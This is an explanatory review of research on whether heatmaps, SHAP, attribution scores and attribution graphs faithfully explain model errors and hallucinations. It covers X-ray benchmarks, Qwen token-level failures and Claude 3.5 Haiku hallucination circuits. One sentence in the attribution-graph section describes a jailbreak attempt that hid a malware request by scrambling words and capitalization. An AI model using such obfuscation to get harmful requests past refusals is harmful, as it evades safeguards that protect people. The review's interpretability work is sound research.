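### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

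Another way to grade a heatmap is to check whether it marks the right place. A 2022 benchmark tested seven heatmap methods this way on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. The test set had 668 images from 500 patients, and the models' task was to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others drew a second set of outlines as a human baseline.

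Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. Maps could be poor even when the model classified accurately. The model was excellent at detecting support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, but the hottest point of the map fell inside the radiologists' outline only 36% of the time.

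Localization improved with the model's confidence. Over all ten findings, the rank correlation between confidence and overlap was 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the scoring makes it hard to establish that heatmaps get worse as a model gets closer to making a mistake. The main comparison with the radiologists covers only true positives, findings that were present and that the model detected, so that the model's errors would not lower the heatmaps' scores. The correlation with overlap also includes false positives and false negatives. The researchers blanked the map if the model's probability fell below a cutoff, so a missed finding combined low confidence with zero overlap, whatever the heatmap had looked like. This pushes the correlation up. When they looked only at true positives and checked whether the hottest point fell inside the outline, confidence was positively correlated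 with success for only four of the ten findings.

False positives are an even harder case. If a model reports a lung lesion in a healthy patient, there is no lesion to outline. Every heatmap then gets an overlap of zero, even the most faithful one, which would show what the model mistook for a lesion.

Even on true positives, a heatmap may be badly placed because of the model. For example, a model might detect collapsed lungs by looking for the chest tubes that doctors use to treat them. A faithful heatmap would mark the tube and score badly against an outline of the collapsed lung. A poor heatmap method that marks the lungs on every X-ray would score better, even though it hides the shortcut. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that they can't tell from a low score alone whether the model, the heatmap or both went wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for chest X-rays,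 avoids this confusion by treating clinical correctness and faithfulness as separate properties. Its three expert radiologists rated only clinical correctness.

### Comparing right and wrong predictions directly

Direct comparisons of heatmaps on right and wrong predictions are hard to find. Prabhushankar and AlRegib provide one, using 500 ImageNet photographs and six networks. For each photograph, they made a heatmap for the predicted class and several contrastive maps, each showing why the network chose that class over one alternative. They treated the explanation as uncertain where the contrastive maps varied most, and measured how much this region overlapped with the original heatmap.

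For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the average overlap was 0.39 when the network was right and 0.52 when it was wrong. In five of the six networks, all four heatmap methods had more overlap on mistakes. In the sixth, Swin, which was the most accurate, two methods had more overlap on mistakes and two had less. One of those two reversals disappeared when the researchers counted only the stronger parts of the maps.

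They conclude that heatmaps deserve less trust on mistakes, which may be true, but overlap doesn't test faithfulness. If a network gives two dog breeds nearly equal scores because of the snout, a faithful map will highlight the snout, and the contrastive maps may well vary there too. The averages also don't separate the effect of being wrong from the effect of being unsure. A comparison of correct and incorrect predictions at equal confidence would do that.

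Other work offers examples instead of measurements. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) observe that ordinary heatmaps often look much the same on right and wrong predictions. For instance, when a model has to tell an albatross from a frigatebird, the map highlights the bird either way. Such a map can correctly show where the evidence is without helping to explain the error. Their method replaces features of a misclassified image with similar ones from correctly classified images until the prediction changes. For a cactus wren that a model had labelled a roadrunner, it identified the head as the reason for the wrong label and the area around the feet as evidence for the right one. They also ran deletion tests but did not report scores separately for right and wrong predictions.

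*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces answers about images to influential training examples, and compares one right answer with one wrong one. For the wrong answer, the influential examples shared a conspicuous visual feature associated with the mistake. This plausibly explains the error, but one pair of answers isn't enough to tell how often the method's explanations are correct.

### Inputs the model knows too little about

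*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) tested whether explanations deteriorate where a model's epistemic uncertainty is high. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model having seen too little relevant data, rather than from noise in the data. A random forest, which is a model made of many decision trees, gives one estimate of this uncertainty, which is higher when the trees' predictions vary more.

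The researchers used four public tabular datasets, covering wine quality, dry beans, rice and *E. coli* proteins, and five kinds of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network. To measure stability, they added a little random noise to an input and compared the order of the feature scores before and after using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. On the wine, bean and rice data, they split the inputs into three groups by uncertainty and took 50 from each. SHAP scores were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, somewhat less stable in the middle group and much less stable in the high-uncertainty group. A further test on photographs of tomato leaves gave similar results for stability.

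An explanation can be unstable and still be faithful. Near the boundary between two classes, a little noise may change which features the model relies on, and a faithful explanation must then change too. So Mikriukov and colleagues also ran a feature-removal test. They took the 50 least uncertain inputs, the 50 most uncertain and 50 chosen at random, and replaced between one and five of the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values from the training data. The model's output changed much more for the least uncertain inputs than for the other two groups, and hardly changed at all for the most uncertain.

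They conclude from this that SHAP scores are unfaithful where uncertainty is high. The result is suggestive, but the confidence problem fully applies to it because they measured the squared change in log-odds. On that scale, the right answer in the earlier example would score nearly four times as high as the wrong one, despite the identical proportional drop. The uncertain inputs probably started with less extreme probabilities, so their outputs would have had less far to move. Removing random features from the same inputs would have helped to show whether this explains the result, but the team describes no such control.

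Another of their experiments is open to the same objection as the X-ray benchmark. They added columns of pure noise to the tables, retrained the models and found that SHAP assigned the noise a larger share of the importance on uncertain inputs. They count this against the explanations, but a model that has learned too little about some inputs may really be using the noise, in which case the SHAP scores are correct.

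Uncertainty is also only a proxy for error. A model can be unsure and right, or confident and wrong, and the study doesn't report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The wine data show how much uncertainty and error can differ. The random forest is less accurate on wine than on the other two datasets in the main experiments, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 against about 0.92 for beans and rice. Wine is also where uncertainty is worst at identifying unstable explanations. The team attributes this to noise from subjective quality ratings, which more data of the same kind would not remove.

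### Withholding explanations from uncertain inputs

Mikriukov and colleagues suggest two uses for these findings. A system could switch to a more thorough explanation method when uncertainty is high, or give no explanation at all. They tested the second option on inputs with varying amounts of noise, counting an explanation as stable if τ was at least 0.7. With a random forest and SHAP, withholding explanations from the more uncertain half raised the share of stable ones among those that remained:

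- from about 64% to 73.5% on wine
- from about 81% to 99.6% on beans
- from about 88% to 100% on rice

However, roughly two in five of the stable explanations disappeared too. Average stability also didn't always improve. With LIME and a neural network on the wine data, it fell slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar proposal. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the proposed system would tell the user that the model lacks training on such cases instead of listing important features. When the classes are hard to separate, it would show a similar case from another class. The evidence for withholding explanations is a set of curves showing how many each cutoff would reject, plus single examples. In one example, SHAP explains the classification of a piece of glass by its barium content and refractive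 index, although the piece is unlike anything in the training data on those two measures. The warning would be useful, but the example doesn't show that SHAP was unfaithful, because the model may have relied on exactly those two features without good grounds.

Withholding explanations makes sense for someone about to act on a prediction, such as a doctor. It is much less useful to a developer, because the rejected cases may include many of the mistakes that need explaining.

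### Unfamiliar text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained text classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on others. In many cases the deletion scores for faithfulness were higher on the unfamiliar text, although they had expected attributions to become less faithful there.

The table gives the accuracy of one classifier trained on Yelp reviews, as an F1 score out of 100. It also gives deletion scores, where higher is better, for the attribution method DeepLift and for a random ranking of the words.

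| Test data | F1 score | DeepLift | Random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift's score on film reviews improves, but only by as much as the score for random deletion. The model's output had become easier to disturb, and DeepLift's small advantage over chance hadn't changed. Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading and recommend judging attributions by how far they beat the random ranking. Some methods don't beat it at all. For a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, ranking words by the model's attention scored 0.22, below the 0.27 for random ranking.

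The Yelp result is only mild evidence that attributions don't have to get worse where a model errs more. Most of the answers on film reviews were still right, so a gap limited to the errors might not show up in the average.

### What people learn from heatmaps on mistakes

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) provides better evidence that heatmaps carry some information about mistakes. Participants saw 89 photographs, of which the classifier ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly, and guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen. One label was always the true one, and the other was the classifier's wrong answer or, if it had been right, a class it often confused with the true one. Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and 46 also saw heatmaps made by a method called Bayesian Teaching.

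Without heatmaps, people mostly assumed that the classifier was right, and chose the true label 73% of the time. Heatmaps made their guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate on the classifier's mistakes and about 3 points less accurate on its correct answers. If the heatmaps had only made people more suspicious, accuracy on the correct answers should have fallen by closer to 14 points. So the heatmaps must have helped people tell mistakes from correct answers, at least somewhat.

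These results overstate how much heatmaps help, however, because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. If the same effects held elsewhere, heatmaps would improve people's guesses overall only when the classifier was wrong more than about 18% of the time. Yang and colleagues also found that heatmaps made guesses worse on 33 of the 89 photographs.

Recognising a defective model seems to be harder than guessing a label. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. When the model had learned from wrong labels, the median rating was 1 or 2, depending on the heatmap method, but most participants said they had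 based their ratings on the predictions. When the model relied on the background of the photograph, the median was 2 or 3, and some participants still recommended it.

The heatmaps weren't to blame in that second case. A heatmap can reveal the cause of an error without convincing people that the model is defective. In a related experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, and the heatmaps highlighted the background. Many of the testers noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but they rejected this model less firmly than models with other defects.

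People may not notice when an explanation is wrong, either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's decisions about time series using highlights meant to show which part of the series the AI had used. Their predictions got worse when only 70% or 55% of the highlights were accurate. But even at 85%, their ratings of the explanations were almost unrelated to how well they predicted the decisions. If a heatmap method failed mainly on a model's mistakes, asking users whether it helped would probably not reveal the problem.

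## Tracing the wrong token in language-model failures

An image classifier makes one choice per image, so its mistake is easy to locate, but a language model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and may go wrong partway through. Tan and colleagues therefore look for the first token that leads to the error and ask why the model chose it over one that would have kept the answer correct. Their cases come from standard benchmarks rather than sentences written for the experiment. All of the cases are failures, so the study can show whether attribution is useful on mistakes, but not whether it is less faithful on them than on correct answers.

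### From one score difference to a score for every token

Before it writes each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Tan and colleagues explain the difference

Δ = score of the wrong token − score of the alternative = h · (w − a).

h is the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces at that point, and w and a are the fixed lists that the model uses to score the wrong token and the alternative. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If Δ is 1, the model gives the wrong token about 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

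To divide Δ among the tokens that the model has read, Tan and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which hands the total back through the network one layer at a time. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, set out the rules:

- Where a unit adds up its inputs, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution. Suppose a unit has 3 points to hand back, and its value of 10 came from inputs of 8, 4 and −2. They receive 2.4, 1.2 and −0.6 points.
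- Where a single value passes through a nonlinear function, its points pass back unchanged.
- Where the network multiplies two values, each receives half of the points. This rule belongs to AttnLRP, the variant that Tan and colleagues chose.

Each token's score is the sum of the points that reach it at the first layer. A positive score means the token pushed the model toward the wrong choice, and a negative score means it pushed the model toward the alternative. The final scores need not add up to Δ, because AttnLRP needs a special rule for the function that sets how much weight the model gives each earlier token, and that rule doesn't preserve the total.

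One of the benchmark prompts asks for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, in Shakespearean style and without commas. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where the alternative was "and". If the model had taken the ban into account, the word "commas" in the prompt should have a clearly negative score, meaning that it counted against writing a comma. Tan and colleagues found such a score when they ran the larger Qwen3-4B on the same text, but not in Qwen3-0.6B. They conclude that the smaller model gave the word too little weight.

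They describe this example differently when they compare attribution methods, crediting AttnLRP with giving high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". The two descriptions could both be right if "commas" had a large positive score. But that would mean the word strongly influenced the model, pushing it towards a comma as if mentioning commas made one more likely. A developer would want to know whether the model overlooked the ban or was misled by it, because the two problems need different fixes.

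### Which failures the method could handle

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures from two models that are very small by 2026 standards. Qwen3-4B produced the failures on GAIA2, a benchmark in which a model acts as an assistant with simulated apps, and Qwen3-0.6B produced those on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable | Average input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
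| GAIA2 | Long tasks with simulated apps | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

A failure was usable if it met three conditions. The first wrong token had to be identifiable. Four large language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each picked a candidate, and people checked the candidates that at least two models agreed on. Second, replacing that token with another had to correct the answer. The researchers looked for a replacement among the failing model's ten highest-scoring tokens, then among those of a larger model, and finally by hand. Third, Δ had to be greater than 1.

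The search for an alternative eliminated the most cases overall. It ruled out 67% of the failures on IFEval, 68% on GAIA2, and a little under 40% on each of the other two benchmarks. On EvalPlus, a further 43% had no identifiable first wrong token.

These conditions favour near misses, because a model that needs only one token changed to get the answer right could already do most of the task. They mostly exclude failures that come from missing knowledge, a bad plan or many small slips, and the causes of those failures are probably the hardest to find by scoring the words of a prompt. So a high success rate on the usable cases can't be extended to the other 59–83% of failures.

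The condition on Δ also removes close calls, where the circuits discussed earlier did badly. It excluded 13% of the failures on MATH but at most 2% on any other benchmark, so it matters less than the search for an alternative.

The choice of alternative token is a fairly minor concern for this result, although a different alternative can change an attribution. Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

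### What the researchers saw in the scores

Two of the researchers inspected the scores, displayed as a coloured map of the text, and judged whether they showed why the model had gone wrong. They found a visible sign in most of the usable cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. In a more detailed analysis of 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the map gave a clue in 34.

The most common sign was a relevant word with too little weight, as in the comma example. Another was an irrelevant word with too much weight. In one EvalPlus task, the model had to write a function that lists the even digits between a and b, where either number can be the larger. The loop should start from the smaller number, with "range(min", but Qwen3-0.6B wrote "range(a". On its map, the "(a" in the function's first line had a high score. The same token contributed much less in Qwen3-8B.

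When the map did not explain an error, the researchers traced how the scores moved between layers. One prompt told Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets. The model had already repeated the request, so it should have written an opening bracket next, but it wrote "First", with a Δ of 5.25. The map showed strong scores on both sides and did not explain why the model wrote "First". The layer-by-layer graph showed that the evidence for the bracket rose sharply at layer 16, but was then outweighed by several large contributions from the word "First" in the prompt. Each node in these graphs is the whole internal state at a token, while other attribution graphs use learned features.

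Judging from the samples they used to check their agreement, the researchers could explain about 18 of 21 cases on IFEval and 24 of 34 on EvalPlus, but only 5 of 16 on MATH, using maps and graphs together. If those samples are typical of the usable cases, the method explained roughly 18% of all the failures collected on IFEval, 14% on EvalPlus and 13% on MATH.

Mathematical errors are hard for this approach to explain because they may not come from any particular token. In one problem, the model had to calculate 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41. It correctly wrote "1.4" but then chose "0" as the next digit. Token scores can show which numbers the model used, but not how it got the calculation wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that such cases need an analysis of individual neurons.

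They also ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the smallest model's IFEval failures. When a larger model preferred the right token, the total scores for the instruction, the task description and the answer so far were all negative. When it still preferred the wrong token, these scores had hardly changed. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But the scores are shares of Δ, and Δ is negative whenever a model prefers the right token, so a shift towards negative scores is largely arithmetic. A more informative result is that the words of the instruction went from not counting against the error at all to clearly counting against it.

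### A readable map and a faithful one

If two people can identify a cause from a map, the map is plausible but may still be unfaithful. The labels "relevant" and "irrelevant" came from the researchers' own understanding of each task, and they could have found many apparent causes with any method that gave suspicious-looking scores to the words of every instruction.

The two researchers often disagreed at first about how to read the cases. Before they discussed their criteria, they agreed on whether a case had an explanation, and of which kind, in 71% of cases on IFEval, 50% on MATH and 47% on EvalPlus. They agreed on which words had too much or too little weight in only 7 of 18 cases on IFEval, where random guesses among the three options would agree about a third of the time. After the discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% for the first judgement and 83% for the second, but they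 report no such figures for the other benchmarks. Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, the code that accompanies the study, doesn't include the failures, so outsiders would have to regenerate them to check the readings.

Grading explanations by which words should matter is particularly risky on errors, for the same reason that grading them by the radiologists' outlines is. Arras and colleagues grade attribution methods by how much of the score falls on a verb's subject. But a model that writes "the keys to the cabinet is" may have matched the verb to "cabinet". A faithful map would then highlight "cabinet" and get a poor grade.

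There are also direct reasons to doubt individual AttnLRP scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the equal-halves rule gives 12 points to the 4 and 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The scores change with the order of multiplication, even though the inputs and output are the same and setting any one of the three numbers to zero always loses the full 24.

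You et al. then tested AttnLRP on BERT, an older language model that they had trained to classify film reviews. They masked one word at a time and compared the change in the output with the word's AttnLRP score. The correlation was only 0.22 for short reviews and 0.25 for long ones. But when they masked many words in order of their scores, AttnLRP separated important words from unimportant ones at least as well as masking them one at a time did. So AttnLRP may be good at finding a group of words that matter together but much worse at measuring how much each one matters alone. The diagnosis that "commas" had too little weight depends on the score of a single word.

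### What the masking test can establish

Tan and colleagues did test their scores by intervention, on 60 failures chosen at random from the four benchmarks. They masked the highest-scoring tokens one at a time until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. With AttnLRP, this took an average of 1.7 masked tokens and succeeded every time. CP-LRP, a related method that treats the attention weights as fixed, needed 2.0. A simpler method based on the model's sensitivity to small changes needed 3.7 and failed in two cases.

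This is better evidence of faithfulness than the readings because it does not depend on anyone's opinion about the task. The tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest clearly had some influence on the errors, and its ranking was more efficient than the simple method's. However, Tan and colleagues did not report how many tokens they would have had to mask at random. Removing two random tokens from a 54-token prompt would probably leave most errors in place, but that is a guess, and in the film-review experiments described earlier, the random ranking accounted for most of the deletion score.

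The test also counts a success as soon as the model stops predicting the original wrong token, even if it switches to another wrong one. As in any deletion test, the gaps left by deletion may themselves affect the output.

The test also doesn't check the most common diagnosis, that a relevant word had too little weight. It removes the words that favoured the error most, and an underweighted word would not be among them because its score is near zero. One could test this diagnosis by deleting the ban on commas from the prompt. Δ should barely change if the ban had almost no influence, and should fall if the word "commas" was pushing the model towards a comma.

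Above all, the study lacks a matched set of right answers. The researchers could have taken prompts on which Qwen3-0.6B chose the right token over a wrong one by a similar margin, and masked the tokens that most favoured the right choice. If that also took about 1.7 tokens, and random masking took many more in both groups, the scores would look equally good on right and wrong answers. If right answers took far fewer tokens, the scores might work better on right answers than on wrong ones. The result of 1.7 is compatible with either outcome.

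A change can also remove an error without acting where the error arose. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three code models that kept using outdated library functions. In one example, a library had removed an argument called "loop" from a function. The model should have closed the bracket, but it favored a comma, which would lead into the old argument. The paper ranked neurons in two ways, by how much attribution linked them to such failures and by how well they could be used to correct them. Only about a quarter to a third of the neurons at the top of one list were also at the top of the other. The paper's repair method raised the share of tasks that the models completed correctly from 20.1% to 66.7%, but the limited overlap suggests that a successful repair is weak evidence of where the failure arose.

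### Removing parts of an image

Models that answer questions about pictures can report objects that aren't there, and researchers can test an explanation of such an error by hiding the part of the image that it blames. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, developed a method for this called EAGLE. It divides the image into small regions and gives each set of regions S the value

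F(S) = p(answer when only S is visible) + 1 − p(answer when S is hidden).

F is high if the regions are enough for the model to produce the answer and the model doesn't produce it without them. EAGLE ranks regions by repeatedly adding the one that raises F the most. For 50 regions, this means comparing 1,275 candidate sets.

Chen and colleagues applied EAGLE to models' wrong answers on RePOPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The errors include reporting objects that were absent and missing objects that were present. The table compares EAGLE with three other attribution methods on the share of image regions that had to be removed to correct the answer, and on how many errors could be corrected by removing at most 10% of the regions.

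| Model | Regions removed, EAGLE | Regions removed, other methods | Corrected within 10%, EAGLE | Corrected within 10%, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 8% | 48–58% | 78% | 19–38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 8% | 45–47% | 80% | 30–42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14% | 54–66% | 74% | 22–35% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 7% | 41–48% | 80% | 29–39% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL 7B wrongly reported a bicycle near a bus stop. When Chen and colleagues removed the image regions that EAGLE had identified, the model said there was no bicycle. They attribute such errors to circular patterns in the background.

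EAGLE has an advantage over at least two of the other methods, LLaVA-CAM and TAM, because it chooses regions by hiding parts of the image, which is also how the test works. LLaVA-CAM relies on the model's sensitivity to small changes, and TAM relies on the model's internal activity. The results show that small removals can correct most of these errors, but without a baseline for removing regions at random, they don't show how unusual that is.

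Hiding a region can also introduce new evidence. When asked about a photograph of a road, the same model overlooked a truck. With the region masked, it answered correctly but described the truck as partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo", presumably the mask. The model may have stopped being misled by the hidden region, or it may have inferred from the mask that something was behind it.

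#### Support for the answer the model did not give

When a model wrongly answered "Yes", Chen and colleagues had EAGLE score support for "No". This changes the question from why the model said "Yes" to what in the picture would have led it to say "No". In the bicycle example, the circular patterns answer the first question. A patch of bare road answers the second well, even though it played no part in the mistake, because a model that sees only road will confidently deny that there is a bicycle.

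The two questions are still related because, if the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1, F for "Yes" equals 2 minus F for "No" for any set of regions. The set that supports "No" least is therefore the one that supports "Yes" most, and the misleading patterns should end up near the bottom of a ranking for "No". However, EAGLE picks regions one by one from the top, so the bottom is whatever is left. Because regions can affect one another's influence, a search for what supports "Yes" might not produce the reverse of that ranking.

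The choice also affects the usual faithfulness scores. Chen and colleagues report that, on these errors, EAGLE does far better than the other methods on insertion and deletion tests, which reveal or hide regions in order of importance. Those scores measure how well the ranking controls the correct answer, which the model had rejected, so a method could do well by finding what makes the model right without identifying what made it wrong. This approach also requires knowing the right answer in advance, which is fine for debugging but not for catching hallucinations in use.

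As with the language-model failures, there is no comparison with correct answers. If a photograph contains a real phone, hiding the phone should change a correct "Yes" to "No", and hiding just as few regions might be enough. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) compares real and hallucinated objects, but it measures attention rather than the effect of hiding regions. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, both kinds of object received almost the same amount of attention. This doesn't test faithfulness, but it means that the amount of attention an object receives can't be used to tell whether it is real or hallucinated.

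## Concept features and attribution graphs on hallucinated and wrong answers

Scoring the words of a prompt can show which ones pushed a model towards a mistake, but not what the model did with them. Concept features are meant to show those intermediate steps. Researchers split a network's internal activity into features, give them names such as "Texas" or "unfamiliar name", and draw a graph of how they affected one another and the output. For a hallucinated answer, the graph might show that the model recognised a name without knowing the answer to the question. But the features never capture all of the activity, and the published comparisons don't establish whether they leave out more on wrong answers than on right ones.

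### From internal activity to a graph

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to produce the same output as the model's layers of neurons from the same input, with a penalty for using many features at once. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many of them each respond to a single recognisable thing. Researchers name a feature by reading passages that activate it.

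An attribution graph links the active features for one prompt. Each arrow carries a number,

contribution of feature A to feature B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B,

and the contributions that reach a feature add up to its total input. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph led from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

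A transcoder never reproduces the model perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues add the difference back as error nodes, which represent activity that no feature captures. An error node can contribute to later features, but it has no inputs in the graph and can't be interpreted. Suppose a feature has a total input of 5. On one prompt, named features might supply 4.5 of this and error nodes 0.5. On another, named features might supply 1.5 and error nodes 3.5. Both sums equal the total input, but named features explain only 30% of it on the second prompt.

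With the error nodes included, the graph's version of the model always gives the model's own output on that prompt, right or wrong. So checking whether the graph reproduces the model's mistakes can't reveal a bad graph, though the same check showed that circuits in GPT-2 small often failed to reproduce them. It is more informative to measure how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, and to test whether changing a feature in the real model has the effect the graph predicts.

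Ameisen and colleagues found that, in one representative graph, features and prompt tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered most. A stricter score, which counts only influence that runs all the way back to the prompt, was 61%. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first from the real model. The graph's version of the model and the real model responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers.

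They did not split any of these figures by correctness. In one of their headline results, features alone, without error nodes, replaced the neurons of an 18-layer research model, and the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the result excludes wrong predictions by design.

The features may well do worse on mistakes, because mistakes tend to happen on unusual inputs. When someone disguised a request for malware by scrambling the words and capitalization, error nodes made up almost all of the graph for the scrambled part. The model rightly refused, so this wasn't a mistake, but the graph could not show why it refused.

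### Why a model answers when it should decline

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study hallucination. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and it apologised and declined to answer. The graph contained "can't answer" features that received input from features active in almost any chat, so in their account declining is the model's default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress this default and the model answers "Basketball".

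If the account is right, a model may hallucinate when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Three interventions support this:

- The researchers turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.
- They turned the same features down on the Jordan question, and the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".
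- They asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and the model named a famous one that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active. When the researchers turned these down far enough, the model declined to answer.

The Karpathy experiment matters most here because it tests the account on a hallucination that the model produced by itself. The model's answer changed in the direction the account predicted. This explains why the model answered rather than declined, but not why it chose that title. Lindsey and colleagues plausibly guess that the model associated Karpathy with deep learning and picked a well-known paper on the subject.

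This mechanism doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. Turning down the known-answer features made the model less willing to answer in both cases, although it was right about Jordan and wrong about Karpathy. The account may therefore be about equally faithful on both, but a user can't tell from an active known-entity feature which answer to trust. The features were weaker for Karpathy, but that could be because Jordan is much more famous. A fairer comparison would use a question about Karpathy that the model answers correctly.

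Turning on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

A standard attribution graph shows only active features, but this kind of hallucination occurs because the "can't answer" features are not active enough. The team found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, and a developer who drew a standard graph of the Karpathy answer could easily miss them. Even with this extra work, the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases are successes. The team doesn't say whether that share was lower for wrong answers.

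*Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) supports the general idea with evidence from another model. It used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a network's activity instead of imitating its computation. It found features that detect whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. Steering with these features made the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also controlled refusals in the chat version.

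A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extended this work beyond English. In Arabic, Google's small Gemma model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this false claim, which fits the view that the features track recognition rather than truth. When the Arabic features were pushed to at least three times their normal strength, German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words appeared. A large enough push can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself, which is a reason for some caution about the large changes in the Anthropic experiments.

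*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that internal states encode patterns of knowledge recall but not truthfulness. If so, a faithful graph of a recalled falsehood could look the same as a graph of a recalled fact. The graph might correctly show that Gemma had recalled "Dubai", but a developer would still need another source to learn that the answer was wrong.

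### Telling wrong answers from right ones by their graphs

In other tasks, graphs of right and wrong outputs do differ. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve logic, arithmetic and school mathematics problems step by step. They drew a graph for each step and reduced it to summary numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did the same for lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B.

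The table gives AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong step above a random right one, so guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the best of the simpler detectors, which used the model's confidence or its internal activity without a graph.

| Task | Steps or lines | Share wrong | Graph classifier | Best simpler detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
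| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| School mathematics | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% |
| Python | 1,447 | 18.4% | 79.9% | 51.4% |
| Java | 3,126 | 38.3% | 68.1% | 57.5% |
| C++ | 3,423 | 33.2% | 72.2% | 59.1% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, though not enough for a practical error detector. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier also had to flag 37% of the right ones. In 10,000 steps containing 120 errors, it would catch 114 of them and raise about 3,700 false alarms. It also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0% on school mathematics, and after training on school mathematics, it scored 45.8% on logic, which is worse than guessing.

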